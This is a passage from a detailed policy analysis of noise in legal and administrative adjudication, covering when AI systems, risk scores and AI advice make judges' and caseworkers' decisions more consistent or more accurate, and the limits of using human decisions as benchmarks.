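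Disagreement can also help the law to develop. When two judges read a statute differently and explain why, an appeal court can compare their arguments, and a minority view may eventually win. According to a study guide by SuperSummary, *Noise* similarly acknowledges that noise can help societies to embrace new values.

But this is a defence of open, reasoned disagreement, and much noise is neither open nor reasoned. If two disability examiners would decide the same file differently and nobody finds out, an appeal court has nothing to compare. If a judge refuses more asylum claims on hot days, the variation doesn't come from a new reading of the law. In an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, Kahneman recommended diverse views while people are working towards a decision, which can reduce variation in the decision itself. An agency could follow this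 advice by having officials with different views debate a recurring question and then adopting one answer for everybody.

Another objection is that rules achieve consistency by ignoring some differences between people. Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice* quotes a passage from *Noise* that defends seemingly cruel rules on the ground that they may reduce noise, but takes seriously the worry that people will not get a fair hearing. Kahneman told Frueh that a decisive fact, or "deal-breaker", should always count. In his view, noise comes from the lesser details, which people tend to weigh wrongly.

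It is hard to know in advance which facts will be decisive. In Houston, a rule based on the court's database would have treated two assaults as alike, although the magistrates' notes showed that one was much more violent. A fair system therefore needs a way for people to raise facts that its designers did not foresee, and deciding when those facts matter will bring back some noise.

### Is a stricter rule-follower a better judge?

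In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier ruling and ignore whether the defendant was remorseful. The defendant's character influenced the judges, who did not reliably follow the ruling. If a judge's job is to apply legal authorities and disregard sympathy, GPT-4o did that job better than the judges.

Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o a better judge. They argue that if it was better than the judges, so were the 91 law students who had decided much as it did in an earlier experiment with the same case. Most of the other models Posner and Saran tried also decided much as the students had.

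The comparison with students does not settle whether less variation means better decisions, because students could be better than judges at applying a ruling they have just read and worse at other parts of the job, such as assessing witnesses. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. GPT-4o never did this, but the judges had only an hour to decide. Posner and Saran accept that there is no objective standard for saying whose decisions were better.

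Posner and Saran also suggest that judges' different philosophies may be a strength of the legal system. To see whether GPT-4o could reproduce that variety, they gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), an article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In the article, five fictional judges disagree about whether trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold the war-crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the war-crimes case using each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time.

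Posner and Saran conclude that AI might decide low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically and society accepts that they should, with human judges able to review the result.

Some judges and scholars claim that language models can make legal interpretation objective by showing how people ordinarily use a word. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that working out the ordinary meaning still requires discretion, and that applying a legal term involves a value judgment. For example, a model might answer "yes" every time it is asked whether "landscaping" covers installing a trampoline, the question in one insurance dispute. That would not settle whether an unclear policy should be read in favour of the customer or the insurer.

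*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, distinguishes whether a method is reliable from whether it measures the right thing. A large survey of breakfast cereal buyers could give a very stable estimate of how hot they think the sun is, but it would be a poor way to measure the sun's temperature. The paper also objects that small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's answer. Even if newer models overcome that problem, they may still measure the wrong thing.

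### When consistency increases errors

Suppose the law requires an agency to grant each of 100 claims, and an AI system decides each one as most adjudicators would. The table compares two agencies whose adjudicators make the same number of errors.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that most adjudicators would grant | 75 (90% would grant) | 60 (90% would grant) |
| Claims that most adjudicators would refuse | 25 (10% would grant) | 40 (40% would grant) |
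| Expected errors by adjudicators | 30 | 30 |
| Errors by the AI system | 25 | 40 |

The system removes all disagreement in both agencies, but it reduces errors in A and increases them in B. In B, a large minority of adjudicators would have been right about 40 claims, but the system always decides as the majority would. A noise audit would show how adjudicators split on each claim, but not which of them were right.

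Some of the best-known evidence that an algorithm can outperform judges comes from bail decisions, where the algorithm's advantage went beyond consistency. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues built a model to predict which defendants would miss court or commit crimes if released. They estimated that following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Sunstein describes these results in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023).

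The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. One reason was that they gave too much weight to the current charge, so a high-risk defendant seemed safe if that charge was minor. Many judges shared this bias, so making them agree would not have removed it. A program trained to imitate their decisions would probably have learned the bias and applied it to every defendant.

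The bail model did better because its designers trained it on what defendants did after release. Its success is weaker support for using a language model on asylum claims, which do not depend on a single measurable outcome. Posner and Saran note that few important legal disputes depend on one.

Consistency makes bias easier to find. Kahneman told Frueh that noise hides people's biases, whereas a bias in a noise-free algorithm is visible and easier to correct. An auditor can change one fact in a file, such as the claimant's nationality, and see whether the decision changes. But until someone finds and fixes the bias, it affects every claimant.

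### Shared errors and appeals

Appeals work best when the second decision-maker does not make the same mistakes as the first. If two adjudicators each err independently in 10% of cases, both err in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If both adopt the answers of one system that errs in 10% of cases, both err in the same 10%, so an appeal from one to the other corrects none of the errors.

Human adjudicators are rarely fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. If each has an error rate of e, and the correlation between their errors is r, then

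share both get wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

The table applies this to 1,000 people who should all win, assuming that everyone who is refused appeals.

| Correlation between errors | Refused at first | Refused again on appeal | Corrected on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 37 | 63 |
| 1 (same system) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A shared system can therefore be more accurate than any single adjudicator and still leave more people wrongly refused. If it erred in 5% of cases, it would wrongly refuse 50 of the 1,000 people, and appealing to the same system would help none of them. The human process would leave 10 or 37 wrongly refused, depending on the correlation.

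The result can change if many people do not appeal. If only two-thirds appeal, human adjudicators with a correlation of 0.3 would leave about 58 people wrongly refused, more than the 50 under the shared system.

Independent appeals also increase the number of people wrongly granted asylum. Of 1,000 people who do not qualify, an adjudicator with a 10% error rate would grant asylum to 100, and a second, independent adjudicator with the same error rate would grant it to another 90 on appeal. A shared system with that error rate would grant it only to the first 100. Whether independent appeals are better overall depends on how much worse it is to refuse a refugee than to grant asylum to someone who does not qualify.

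An agency could preserve some independence by having a person decide the appeal without seeing the system's answer, or by using a different model. Buying a second system from another company may not be enough, because both systems could be built on the same underlying model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research suggesting that such systems tend to exclude the same people.

### People who are refused everywhere

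Researchers call this pattern outcome homogenization. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures it as

homogenization = observed share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if failures were independent

Two adjudicators who copy one system with a 10% error rate score 10% / 1% = 10. Three score 10% / 0.1% = 100. The measure also works for people, and the human adjudicators with a correlation of 0.3 would score 3.7.

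For adjudication, the measure should count only wrongful refusals. Suppose 30% of claimants do not qualify, and two judges correctly refuse exactly those people. If their refusals were independent, both judges would refuse the same claimant in 9% of cases. They do so in 30%, so counting all refusals gives a score of 3.3 (30% divided by 9%), although neither judge has made a mistake.

Much of the debate about homogenization concerns hiring, where many firms may screen applicants with the same algorithm. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the philosophers Creel and Hellman consider it unfair to exclude the same people everywhere, even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

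In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that sharing an algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will not get one, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. They accept that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed mark, more people would get jobs under varied algorithms, because each applicant would need to pass only one.

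Asylum and disability benefits are closer to the fixed-mark case, since one person's success does not take a place from another. Shared errors can therefore increase the number of people who lose at every stage. If the number of places in the St. Louis housing support is fixed, Hedden and Raghavan's reply fits that case better.

Another argument for varied decision-makers is that they give more people some chance of success. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this when some people have stronger claims than others. Their doubt is even more persuasive in law, because a person who qualifies for asylum is entitled to it, and a chance of getting it is not enough.

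Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the method each member would otherwise use. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and two separate assessments together give the firms more information than one shared assessment. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) extends this warning to courts. The proof does not carry over directly, because judges do not compete for claimants as firms do for applicants. Courts that share an algorithm more clearly risk losing the independent check that an appeal provides.

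An agency might keep the benefit of separate assessments by combining several models into one decision. If three models each erred independently in 10% of cases, a majority vote would err in 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and the same three models would assess every claimant. The improvement would be smaller if the models shared many of their mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan find that such a combination can do at least as well as separate algorithms, but are unsure whether it is practical.

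### Which findings support which claims about AI

| Finding about people | What it supports | What a stronger claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Judges give different sentences on the same file | A fixed AI system could vary less than judges do | Evidence that its sentences are also better |
| At least 20% of the New York asylum decisions were wrong, if every claim had one right answer | AI could reduce errors | The AI system's own error rate on similar claims |
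| Asylum decisions vary with the weather and the previous case | AI that never receives this information would remove an influence that nobody defends | Evidence that it does not add worse errors |
| Bail judges give too much weight to the current charge | A model trained on later outcomes can predict risk better than judges | Evidence that the legal question is mainly one of prediction |

The Canadian refugee cases are evidence for keeping separate decision-makers. Norris estimated that second judges would have overturned about three times as many refusals if every claimant had reached them. If the court used one AI system at both stages, the decisions at the two stages would rarely differ and few refusals would be overturned, even if the first decisions were no better than before.

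## What happens to consistency when people decide with AI advice?

AI advice makes decisions more consistent when adjudicators follow it to a similar degree, but it can make them less consistent when only some adjudicators follow it. American judges differ widely in how often they follow risk-score recommendations. The effect of AI assistance on consistency remains uncertain because most evaluations have measured whether it saves time, changes average decisions or improves accuracy. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that little is known about how responses to AI advice vary from judge to judge.

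### How advice can narrow or widen differences

A hybrid process is one in which a person decides after seeing an AI system's output, or an AI system checks a person's draft. Suppose two judges each grant 50% of asylum claims without help, and their court gives them a system that recommends granting 20%. One judge follows it in 90% of cases and the other in 30%, regardless of the case. Each judge's new grant rate is

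share of cases followed × 20% + share not followed × 50%

The first judge's rate falls to 23% and the second judge's to 41%. The advice has created an 18-point gap where none existed.

The judges may still agree more often than before, because judges with equal grant rates can grant different claims. The table shows how often they would disagree about the same claims. It assumes that both would have granted every claim the system recommends granting, and that each decides independently when to follow the system's advice.

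| Disagreement without advice | Both follow it in 90% of cases | One follows it in 90%, the other in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 23% |

If two judges followed the advice unevenly, a pair who used to agree on everything would disagree on 20% of claims, while a pair who used to disagree on 40% would disagree on only 23%, even though their grant rates would now differ. A court that looked only at grant rates would wrongly conclude that the advice had made the second pair less consistent.

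Real judges follow advice in some cases and not in others. If a strict judge accepts only recommendations to refuse and a generous judge accepts only recommendations to grant, the advice will make their decisions differ more.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges vary greatly in how often they follow a tool's recommendations to release defendants before trial. Fifteen percent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet the two groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate.

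The tool did not necessarily cause this spread. A lenient judge's decisions would match most release recommendations even if the judge never saw them. To find out whether a tool makes judges more consistent, researchers need to compare judges' decisions with and without it.

### Risk scores in Virginia

The best field evidence is about risk scores. Most of these scores add up points for facts that predict reoffending, such as age and criminal record. These scores are much simpler than language models, so judges may respond differently to advice that a language model supports with fluent reasons.

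In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state chose a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of this group and recommended a lighter alternative for them, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose risk scores were just low enough for a recommended alternative to jail or prison with those whose scores were just too high. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Defendants with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for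 an alternative.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared how sentencing changed for eligible and ineligible defendants after the score's introduction. They found no overall change in how many eligible defendants were incarcerated or for how long. Judges had apparently become more lenient with people who received the recommendation and harsher with people who did not. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

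Virginia's judges disagreed about whether to consider the score, and one compared it to a psychic's advice. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered it, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

These differences may have affected defendants unequally. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much each judge's sentences changed at the cutoff, and looked separately at the half who responded most. Among these judges, sentences for black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants after the score was introduced. They found no evidence of such an increase statewide. Some judges were probably in the responsive half by chance, so the result is only suggestive. But they also mention earlier research on bail in which racial disparities grew after courts adopted risk scores, largely because some regions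 used the scores more than others.

Judges can depart from a score and still agree with one another if most of them depart from it for the same reason. Virginia's score added 13 points for being under 30, more than the 9 it added for five or more incarcerations as an adult. But many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, and defendants under 23 were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative sentence than older defendants with the same score.

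### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. Kentucky's bail judges already received a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom the recommendation was not to require money, with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no such recommendation. Decisions not to require money increased by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group. The recommendations may not explain the whole increase, because the new policy also made judges consider the predictions, which they had apparently been using in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for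 this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendations alone, in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Albright's explanation is that judges who follow official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac something similar. Incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points after Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, even though that score could only lengthen the recommended sentences. Judges may have been more willing to be lenient when they could point to a low score to justify it.

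Albright's estimates are averages across judges, so they do not show whether the recommendations brought judges' decisions closer together. Albright also reports, in slides, that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk, so the same recommendation does not guarantee the same treatment.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

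Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected bail hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that comes with a recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The figures below come from the trial's interim data.

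| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Seeing the score made the judge's decision about 5.6 percentage points more likely to match it. But the judge required cash bail almost as often with the score as without it, so comparing decision rates alone would have missed the effect.

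These figures measure how often judges agree with the score, not with each other. If two judges departed from the score independently, the rise from 69.9% to 75.5% would reduce their disagreement with each other from 42% to 37%. The actual effect could be smaller or larger, because judges may ignore many of the same recommendations.

The trial also tested accuracy. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the hearings in which the judge saw the score were selected at random, both sets of hearings should contain the same share of people who would miss court or commit a crime on a signature bond. If fewer of those people receive a signature bond when the judge sees the score, correspondingly more must receive cash bail. Researchers can therefore calculate the change in errors from the behaviour of people on signature bonds.

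The score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following it automatically would generally have produced more errors, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have made the decisions less accurate.

An average effect near zero can hide changes for particular groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found that the score had little overall effect. But it also found signs that the score made decisions more lenient towards women at every level of risk and harsher towards men with high scores.

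Making every judge follow a score to the same degree would prevent useful departures from it as well as harmful ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

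### Language models for judges and caseworkers

The largest trial of a language model in court took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received the chatbot and training in its use, a second of 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and a third of 182 received only the general course.

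Court records were available only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the chatbot and its training. They estimate that a district with the median share resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. This comparison is less reliable than one between individual judges would be, because districts may differ in other ways and the records cover only one year after the chatbot was introduced.

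Written opinions also seemed to improve. A language model compared opinions each judge had written before and after the experiment began. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges given the chatbot and training in how to use it, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

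None of these outcomes shows whether two judges would decide the same case the same way. Even a fall in appeals is weak evidence of consistency, since people also consider cost and delay when they decide whether to appeal.

The trial does show that some judges can use the same tool much more than others. Judges given targeted training sent about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those given only the general course sent about 25 more. Judges mostly asked the chatbot to clarify legal concepts or help with drafting. Such help probably affects the outcome less than a recommendation to grant or refuse would, so it may also affect consistency less.

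The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other searches for and summarises information about conditions in applicants' countries. According to EIN, a British immigration law website, the pilots ran between May and December 2024.

The headline results are time savings. The minister Alex Norris (2026) reported in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. According to a Home Office written answer also titled *Asylum*, officials logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without, and 270 with the search tool and 214 without.

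The summaries' accuracy was less encouraging. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice for an event at the London university, reports that the Home Office removed nearly one in ten summaries because of their flaws. Specialists checked every summary during the pilot. Dropping this check might save more time, but officials would then receive the flawed summaries too.

Neither time savings nor accurate summaries show that officials decide more consistently. Two officials who read the same summary may agree more often because they notice the same facts, but both may miss whatever it leaves out. If one reads the summary and the other reads the full transcript, the tool could add a new source of inconsistency. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the search tool as available to all asylum decision-makers. This tool could give them a common starting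 point, but it could also give them different answers if they word their questions differently.

In a later answer, Norris said that officials cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim. But a tool can influence a decision without recommending one. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, both tools create new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only organise the original material. An official who relies on that text has partly delegated to the tool the choice of which facts to consider.

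### What advice does to appeals

AI advice can make a first decision more accurate but make an appeal less likely to correct its errors. Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims. An adjudicator without advice would wrongly refuse 200 of them, and an AI system would wrongly refuse 100. Adjudicators who see the system's advice follow it 80% of the time, regardless of the case, and otherwise make their own independent errors. Everyone who is refused then appeals to a second adjudicator.

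| Who sees the advice | Wrongly refused at first | Wrongly refused again on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adjudicator | 200 | 40 |
| Both adjudicators | 120 | 72 |
| Only the first | 120 | 24 |

When both adjudicators see the AI's advice, fewer people lose at the first decision, but more lose in the end than without any AI. Giving the advice only to the first adjudicator works best, which keeps the appeal independent.

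It may be difficult to keep the system's output away from the second adjudicator. If an asylum official copies part of an AI summary into a refusal letter, the appeal judge will read it too. The judge would need the original transcript to notice what the summary had left out.

### Checking a draft after the decision

An AI system can instead check a decision after a person has drafted it. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight, software that the US Social Security Administration gave to disability appeals staff in late 2017 and to hearing offices in late 2018. At the hearing level, a judge writes instructions and a decision writer turns them into a draft. Insight then checks the draft for about 30 kinds of possible problem. For example, it can check whether an age rule cited in the draft fits the claimant's date of birth.

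This order protects the judge's independence better than giving advice at the start, because the judge has already reached a view. Insight also does not recommend a result or a particular correction, so the judge must decide whether a flagged problem matters.

The checks can catch faulty reasoning without removing the main source of disagreement. As with the vocational grid, two judges who disagree about how much work a claimant can still do could reach opposite decisions that both pass every check.

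The agency's internal studies associated Insight with better quality and faster processing. These measures do not show whether judges agreed more often about who was disabled, and according to Glaze and colleagues, formal evaluation of accuracy and of how often cases are sent back has been limited. In the first release, appeals staff chose whether to use the software, so its users may already have been more careful than their colleagues. Hearing and appeals staff both use Insight, which also risks making their reviews less independent. If they rely on the same checks, both groups may miss a problem that the software cannot detect.

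*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes China's Same Type Case Reference system, in which software finds and analyses similar cases and drafts judgments. A judge who sees the similar cases before deciding is receiving advice. If the software instead warned the judge that a finished draft departed from those cases, it would be acting as a check.

Describing what the software does doesn't show that it makes judges more consistent. Warnings could reduce level noise by drawing unusually strict and lenient judges towards the usual result. But they would also discourage justified exceptions if the software matched cases on too few facts. Albright's explanation for Kentucky suggests that judges might also follow the usual result because they would take the blame if they departed from it. Their decisions would then become the precedents for later warnings, so growing agreement could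 partly reflect earlier pressure to agree.

A court could learn more by recording each judge's decision before the warning appears and again afterwards. If several judges decided the same files this way, the court could see whether the warnings increased agreement and which decisions changed.

### Sorting cases without advising on them

AI can also change the order in which people decide cases. Glaze and colleagues describe a Social Security Administration project that grouped similar disability appeals. The same staff handled the same cases, but working through similar ones together appeared to reduce processing time and the need to redo faulty work. Grouping might also help one person treat similar cases alike, but it would not make two people with different standards agree.

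In another project, a model estimated each claimant's chance of winning, and staff generally started with the claimants most likely to win. The agency hid the estimates from adjudicators to avoid influencing them. The model predicted that about 10% of the cases would succeed, compared with the usual rate of 2.5% to 3%, but an overestimate affected a claimant's place in the queue, not the decision.

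Hiding the estimates keeps adjudicators' judgments independent only if they cannot guess the estimates. An adjudicator who knows that strong claims come first may read the early files more favourably. Sorting can also make inconsistency harder to measure if the claims most likely to succeed go to particular adjudicators, because their grant rates could no longer be compared with their colleagues'.

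## Can human decisions serve as the right answers when humans disagree?

An AI system's agreement with past decisions measures how well it predicts adjudicators, not how often it is right. When adjudicators disagree, a system can match them more often than they match one another just by giving the more popular answer. Bail is unusual because researchers can check decisions against what happened later, but only for defendants whom judges released.

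### The agreement ceiling

Suppose 80% of adjudicators would grant each claim in a set. Two randomly chosen adjudicators would both grant a claim 64% of the time and both refuse it 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time. A system that grants every claim without reading the files would agree with a randomly chosen adjudicator 80% of the time, which is 12 percentage points higher. But if the law requires the agency to refuse these claims, all of the system's decisions are wrong.

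More generally, let q be the share of adjudicators who would grant a particular claim. A system that grants it matches a share q of them, and a system that refuses it matches 1 − q. The highest possible agreement over a set of claims is therefore

ceiling = average of max(q, 1 − q)

If a share q of adjudicators favour one result on a claim, two adjudicators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is never above the ceiling, which is the highest rate at which a system can agree with an adjudicator. The gap is widest when three-quarters of adjudicators favour one result. Two adjudicators then agree 62.5% of the time, while a system can agree with an adjudicator up to 75% of the time.

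A system can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another, although AI researchers have often assumed otherwise. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Their two simulated people followed the same rule with random variation, and a program trained on their answers learned the rule without the variation. The program's agreement with them was about 0.35 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.16 between the two simulated people. Correcting for chance therefore does not remove the system's advantage, although it would help identify a system that grants everything, because that system's kappa would be zero.

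An agency that wants to know its ceiling needs several independent decisions on each file, and a small group will make the ceiling look too high. If adjudicators are evenly split on every claim, the true ceiling is 50%, but five adjudicators cannot split evenly, and their majority will average 69% of the votes. The term "percentage agreement" can also mislead. *Beyond correlation* (2024) defines it as the share of votes for the most popular answer. If four of five adjudicators grant a claim, that share is 80%, although only six of the ten possible pairs of adjudicators agree.

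When an agency knows only the average rate A at which two adjudicators agree, it can still put limits on the ceiling:

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If A is 68%, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if adjudicators split 80 to 20 on every claim, and 68% if they are unanimous on some claims and evenly split on the rest. In the New York asylum cases from 2003, two judges would have agreed on at most 71.2% of claims. Assuming equal caseloads, a system that did not know which judge decided each claim could therefore have matched at most about 83% of the decisions.

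A system given the judge's identity can exceed the ceiling by learning that judge's habits. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) trained programs on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The best programs trained on a single judge's rulings scored 92.85 out of 100, while one trained on many judges' rulings scored 82.63. Picking the best programs exaggerates the difference, and some judges may have had more predictable cases. Even a real improvement would come from reproducing the differences between judges that a consistent system is supposed to remove.

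### When the correct system scores worst

Ranking AI systems by how often they agree with human decisions can produce a badly wrong order. Suppose an agency receives 100 claims and the law requires it to grant them all. For 70 of the claims, 90% of adjudicators would grant them. For the other 30, only 20% would, because most adjudicators make the same mistake.

| | Correct decisions | Agreement with a random adjudicator | Agreement with the majority |
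|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adjudicator | 69% | 78% | 87% |
| System that follows the majority | 70% | 87% | 100% |
| System that is always right | 100% | 69% | 70% |

The system that makes no errors has the lowest agreement on both measures. An agency that chose its system by agreement would buy the one that wrongly refuses 30 people.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against people's combined answers can be a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound does not hold in this example, where the system that follows the majority scores 100% but is right only 70% of the time. It may be useful when people tend to make different mistakes, but an agency would first need a reason to believe that its adjudicators do not share many of theirs.

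Disagreement can also hide the difference between a good system and a poor one. If adjudicators are evenly split on a claim, either answer matches half of them, so an expert and a coin toss score the same. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with chest X-rays in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They compared the answers of three radiologists and several AI models with the majority answer of five other radiologists on each image.

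The three radiologists matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five were close to unanimous, and 63% when they split three to two. The radiologists scored 0.98 at spotting medical devices such as tubes on the near-unanimous images, on a scale that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. Two leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the three-to-two images, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. A test using only the disputed images would have made the models look slightly better than the radiologists.

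Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of human agreement. An asylum or disability agency could do the same after a noise audit. If an AI system did poorly on files that nearly all adjudicators decide alike, that would be a clear warning. Even if it did well on them, it could be repeating an error that all the adjudicators share.

### Choosing a reference standard

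The easiest reference standard to obtain is a single past decision, because agencies already have millions of them. Each decision includes noise from the adjudicator who made it. If adjudicators are right 80% of the time, a perfect system will match only 80% of their decisions. A system that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, will match 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so a ten-point difference in accuracy appears as a six-point difference in agreement.

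Past decisions can also be easy to match because most of them went the same way. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Always answering "violation" would have matched the court in 17 cases. The model also matched it in 17 with two of the three prompts, and in 18 with the third. One of the two prompts that scored 17 produced the legal reasoning that law students rated most thorough.

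The model in that test used the facts as the court summarised them in its judgment, after hearing both sides. A judge starts with a much less orderly file. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) notes that many studies use information that becomes available only with the decision. Its own forecasts used only documents filed before the decision and were right about 60% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common of three outcomes.

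A majority vote of independent adjudicators is less noisy than one person's decision, but it can still be unstable. If 60% of adjudicators would grant a claim, two chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time. The majority votes of two three-person panels would still disagree 46% of the time. Enlarging the panels reduces this disagreement only slowly when opinion is nearly even, and it won't correct a mistake that most adjudicators make.

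A majority vote also doesn't show when a case was close. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a program that predicts exactly how people will split on each question. If people split 60 to 40, the program reports 60% confidence in the majority's answer. The program would appear underconfident on a standard calibration test, because the majority's answer always counts as correct. To pass, it would have to report near-certainty even on questions that divide people.

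An agency could instead ask a panel of experts to study each file and agree on an answer. More time and expertise should remove some careless mistakes, but the agency still has to choose the experts. The Polish psychologists granted disability support more often than the physicians, so a panel drawn from either profession would count many of the other's decisions as errors. Panel members can also reach agreement by deferring to whoever speaks first. Elangovan and colleagues argue that bringing in another expert to break a tie simply adds another opinion, since a different expert might have broken the tie the other way.

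Appeal results carry legal authority, but they cover a selected group of cases. Most appeals come from people who were refused, so the results reveal wrongful refusals far more often than wrongful grants. A refusal that nobody appeals may also be wrong. An appeal may succeed because of new evidence or a procedural fault, and a court may reject one after finding only that the first decision was reasonable. American appeal courts also differ widely in how often they send asylum cases back, so the same refusal could count as correct in one region and mistaken in another.

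Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing a case to which the law gives one answer. For example, a test file might describe a claimant whom the Social Security grid requires an adjudicator to find disabled, so a system that denies the claim has made an error. But the file would have to state how much work the person can do, which is the hardest question in real claims. Designed cases are therefore useful for catching violations of clear rules, but they are a poor measure of accuracy on an agency's usual caseload. The designers can also be mistaken about how clear the law is, as Posner and Saran suspected had happened with the South Dakota versions of the car accident case.

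### Checking bail decisions against later events

Later outcomes, such as whether a released defendant returns to court, have the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of the case. However, researchers observe an outcome only if the decision allowed it to occur, a difficulty known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the defendants whose behaviour is known are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release.

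An algorithm can look better than it is when judges use information that is missing from its data. Suppose judges release young men facing serious charges only when their families come to the hearing, and those men usually return to court. If the database does not record who attended, all young men with such charges will look safe to release. The algorithm would then recommend releasing the ones whom judges had good reason to detain, and because those men were detained, the data would not show whether they would have returned to court.

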